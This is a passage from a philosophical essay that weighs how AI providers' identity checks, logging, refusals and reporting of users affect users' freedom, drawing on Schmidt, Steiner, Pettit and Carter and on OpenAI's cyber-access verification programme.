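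The discretion score falls for identity checks and long-term logs because a statute can specify when companies may reject someone and who may read the records. The score for reporting doesn't fall, since a law with secret criteria is no easier to challenge than a company policy with secret criteria. In a country without independent courts, discretion would be 3 in every row. If the law also punished users for asking, the scores for penalties and deterrence would rise throughout.

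### Identity checks and a test for meaningful loss

Anthropic says it checks identities because "being responsible with powerful technology starts with knowing who is using it," as quoted by TechRadar. A check usually takes only a few minutes, but it can exclude some people. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company accepts only an original, physical ID issued by the government of a supported country, not digital ID cards, mobile driver's licences or temporary paper IDs. Nobody can manually override a result, and OpenAI doesn't give further details about individual decisions. Anyone who isn't approved keeps the access they already had.

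How much identity checks and logging reduce users' freedom depends heavily on which uses they apply to. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes three levels of access. People could use AI for learning anonymously, without anyone tracing their use. For research and development, they would have to identify themselves, and the provider would record their use. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable systems, with full logging. A company that required a passport from every user would remove anonymous help for all purposes, including tasks such as correcting a novelist's punctuation, which would need no ID under this scheme.

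The checks required for access to dangerous abilities can also involve much more than showing a passport. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cybersecurity defenders better AI than attackers, suggests assessing an organisation's security practices and running background checks on its staff. Access to the riskiest models might be limited to secured terminals in controlled buildings. A freelancer working from home would then effectively have no access, even with a clean record.

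The grades don't show where a trivial loss ends and a serious one begins. A reasonable test is that a practice *meaningfully* reduces someone's freedom if, compared with the same service without it:

1. It makes something that matters to her clearly harder or riskier, or leaves it up to someone who needn't give her a reason.
2. She can't undo this at a small cost in time, money or privacy.

"Clearly harder" might mean that the user's chance of success falls by at least 0.2, though any threshold would be arbitrary. The test leaves out whether the practice is justified. For nearly everyone, a refusal to write a rude limerick does not meet the test, because they can use another chatbot or write the limerick themselves in ten minutes.

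A harder case is a freelance researcher who analyses malware for a living. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives "verified defenders" what OpenAI calls "more capable and permissive models". Besides passing an ID check, she has had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey since 1 September 2026, or else her account returns to the standard level of access, Biometric Update reports. (OpenAI had originally announced this for 1 June.)

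The passkey is a small nuisance that doesn't meaningfully reduce her freedom, and it also protects her account from thieves. The ID check is a small burden too if she has a valid passport and already works under her own name. But some security researchers publish under pseudonyms, and for them the check creates a record that ties a legal name to years of questions about malware. Anthropic tells its users that its contracts allow partners to use users' data only for verification and preventing fraud. That promise makes the record less of a burden for these researchers but doesn't remove the burden entirely.

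Rejection is the most serious possibility. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user who had been in the programme since April describes moving to a new account on the advice of OpenAI's support staff. The user passed Persona's check and then read that their identity "couldn't be verified" or that the account was ineligible. This may have happened because OpenAI lets each individual verify only one account, but the message didn't include that reason. One post can't show how often this happens. If the freelancer is rejected and her clients expect work that the standard model refuses, she meets both conditions of the test.

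So compared with a company that offers the same models to everyone, the programme doesn't meaningfully reduce most applicants' freedom, but it does reduce the freedom of those who need a pseudonym or whom OpenAI rejects without a reason. Compared with OpenAI keeping the models to itself, approved researchers have more freedom and rejected ones have the same amount.

### From one user's loss to everyone's freedom

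All these grades count only what a practice takes from a user and leave out what it protects. The novelist would lose nearly every option she has if a bomb went off while she was visiting a courthouse for research. A refusal policy that stops a bomber therefore also protects her, even though it restricts what she can do as a user.

Schmidt (2013), in *Freedom and its Distribution*, makes a similar point about seat belts and addictive drugs. A law that limits what someone may do today can leave her with more freedom over her whole life if it prevents a crippling injury or an addiction. He sees some policies called paternalistic as moving freedom from one part of a life to another. Refusing weapon-making instructions fits this reasoning well, since most people will never want the instructions and everyone wants to survive.

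Schmidt also puts a comparison of this kind into his definition of unfreedom. He counts a person as unfree to do something, and not merely unable, only if someone could have brought about a better distribution of freedom in which she could do it. If answering everyone's questions about nerve agents would make the distribution worse, a chemist who gets no answer is unable to learn the method from the chatbot but isn't unfree to learn it. This seems to bring back a version of the problem with Locke's fence, because we would have to work out how a refusal affects everybody before we could say whether it made one user unfree. It is simpler to say that the user has lost something and then ask what other people gained.

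Several of the practices do very little to protect people's freedom. Refusing to criticise a government, for example, protects hardly anyone's freedom except the officials', and Mills's permission to protect other people's rights would not cover it.

### Is there only so much liberty?

Hillel Steiner would object that there is no net loss or gain of liberty to calculate. His Law of Conservation of Liberty, discussed in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Comments on Hillel Steiner’s Essay on Rights* (1996), holds that the total amount of liberty never changes, so people can gain liberty only if others lose it.

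This follows from how Steiner describes freedom. He thinks a particular freedom, specified in full, can belong to only one person at a time. Two tennis players can both be free to compete at Wimbledon, but they can't both be free to win it. New inventions don't add to the total either, because each new item gives its owner a freedom and everyone else an unfreedom. A modern householder can fetch a beer from his refrigerator, which a citizen of classical Athens couldn't do, but he is unfree to fetch one from any of his neighbours' refrigerators.

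The law implies that chatbots never made humanity freer and that refusals don't make it less free. A refusal only leaves control with the company. In a footnote to *How Free* (1983), Steiner quotes a similar remark by Marx that a country with censorship does have freedom of the press, but the government has it and the censor enjoys it every day. If Steiner is right, we should ask who ends up with freedom under a policy instead of whether the policy increases it. He also wouldn't have to answer people who want to invade one person's liberty to increase the total, since the total can't increase.

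There are good reasons to reject the law. The 1996 review points out that each Wimbledon finalist is free to concede the match, even though they can't both do so. In Schmidt's example, one man breaks another's legs. The victim can do much less than before, and it is hard to see who has gained what he lost.

Schmidt also quotes an example of Carter's that shows how the total can change even if we think of freedom as access to physical space. Imagine a room with ten places to stand. If two people divide it with a wall, each can use five places:

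5/10 + 5/10 = 1

If they share it, each can use any place except the one where the other is standing:

9/10 + 9/10 = 1.8

Sharing the room nearly doubles the total. A chatbot is even easier to share, because one person's question about a lease barely affects anyone else's chance of asking the same thing. If the chatbot refuses to answer, the user loses a freedom that the company doesn't gain in any useful sense. Steiner's law fits better where people compete for something scarce, such as computing power.

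Contrary to Steiner, Elizabeth Anderson argues that if we count only negative liberty, each property right causes a massive net loss of liberty, because the right restricts billions of people to benefit one owner (quoted on the blog emptywheel, 2019). Property then has to be justified in some other way, for example by the opportunities it creates. By the same reasoning, a company would have to justify its exclusive control of its model by what people gain from that control.

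The law seems least believable when applied to mass murder, the case that matters most here. If someone uses an AI model to plan an attack that kills a hundred people, the survivors become free to move through the places where the victims would have been, so on Steiner's accounting the total amount of freedom apparently stays the same. Judging whether a refusal protects freedom requires a measure on which mass murder reduces it.

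### Guns, dangerous knowledge and mutual domination

Andreas Schmidt wrote about dangerous power again in a 2018 paper on gun control. MacRae's *Does domination require unequal power?* describes Schmidt's central example, a Wild West town with no law, where whoever shoots first will almost certainly kill and nobody avenges the victims. The residents all have equal power, and each can kill any other with impunity.

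Schmidt counts any unchecked power to interfere as domination, so everyone in this town dominates everyone else, which Schmidt calls mutual domination. If domination instead required an unfair imbalance of power, nobody in the town would dominate anyone. On Schmidt's view, people can't make themselves free just by arming themselves as heavily as their neighbours, so republicans who want to reduce domination have a reason to control guns even if nobody is currently shooting.

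An informal note, *Axioms and Theorems of Republican Liberty*, shows with numbers why equality isn't enough. It measures one person's capacity to dominate another by dividing the harm she could inflict by what she would lose by inflicting it. If each person in a town could do 5 units of harm at a loss of 1, each has a capacity of 5, and the difference between any two people is 0. The difference is also 0 in a town without guns, where everyone's capacity is 0. Only the absolute figures, 5 and 0, show that the first town is far more dangerous.

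Police and courts reduce this capacity by threatening to punish its use. If a murderer can expect punishment worth 50 units, the figure drops from 5 to 0.1. But this works poorly against an attacker who expects to die or doesn't care about prison. The surest way to reduce his capacity is to keep him from getting the means to attack.

That reasoning also applies to AI systems that could help one person do great harm. If a chatbot gave anyone a complete and reliable method for starting an epidemic, each user would have power over everybody else, and having the same power would protect nobody. The argument for control is stronger here than it is for guns, because a gun can sometimes stop a gunman, but owning one pathogen is no defence against another.

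However, Pettit counts only power that is ready for use, and knowledge alone isn't. A novelist with a bomb plan in her notes would still need materials, skill and a willingness to handle explosives. The argument gets stronger as AI systems do more of the remaining work. Working attack software is already close to a finished weapon, so it resembles a gun more than the courthouse plan does. But defenders can use the same software to find and fix their own weaknesses, so *Asymmetry by Design* would give it to them rather than simply lock it away.

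A company that refuses dangerous requests still has a model that could answer them, and it can give access to anyone it approves. Refusals could then replace mutual domination with domination by the company. Hamilton writes that people are free in the republican sense when they have "antipower", meaning reciprocal power over whoever governs their lives. For users, that would mean outside audits, courts or some other way to hold the company to account, rather than dangerous capabilities of their own.

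Defenders of gun ownership reply that weapons have sometimes helped oppressed people resist violence. This reply has some force for AI too, because a dissident may need help with encryption or avoiding surveillance, and refusing her leaves her more exposed to her government. But it hardly applies to instructions for making a pathogen, which she couldn't use to protect her basic liberties without threatening everyone else's. Schmidt's argument therefore supports narrow refusals of help that would put many people at one person's mercy, but not refusals to write protest flyers, which give the writer no such power.

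### Can one person's gain make up for another's loss?

The abolition of slavery is the easiest case of a gain in freedom that outweighs a loss. *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3* points out that abolition freed the slaves but also took away the owners' freedom to beat them without legal interference, and asks what unit would let us subtract one from the other. We don't seem to need a unit here, just as we can see that an elephant is larger than a dog without measuring either. We need one only when the gain and the loss are closer in size.

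Refusing to give weapon-making instructions is also fairly easy to justify. Each innocent user loses a minor option that she probably never wanted, while anyone an attack would have killed keeps all of their freedom. Schmidt argues that extra freedom, like extra money, is usually worth less to someone who already has plenty. This strengthens the case for refusing, because the users who lose this option keep nearly all their others.

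Reporting is much harder. In the invented example of 100 million users, a company made 44 correct reports and 100 false ones. Suppose each false report leads to 54 days in custody, the time that the farmer in Espírito Santo spent there. Innocent users then lose

100 × 54 = 5,400 days.

If just one of the 44 planners would have killed someone with 40 years left to live, the reports save

40 × 365 = 14,600 days.

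If we simply add up everyone's freedom, the policy increases the total even if the other 43 planners would never have hurt anyone. Schmidt argues that we should not simply maximise this total, because it can be unfair to impose a great burden on one person for other people's benefit. He uses John Broome's example of a mission so dangerous that whoever goes will probably die. Sending one candidate would do the most good because her talents make success more likely, but each candidate has a claim to a fair chance of staying behind.

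Crime novelists are in a similar position under a reporting policy. They bear much more than their share of the risk of a false report, although they are no more dangerous than anyone else. Careful reviewers and police could reduce this unfairness, and a wrongly reported user could be owed compensation. Neither would give her back the 54 days she was locked up, and the life the policy saved was someone else's.
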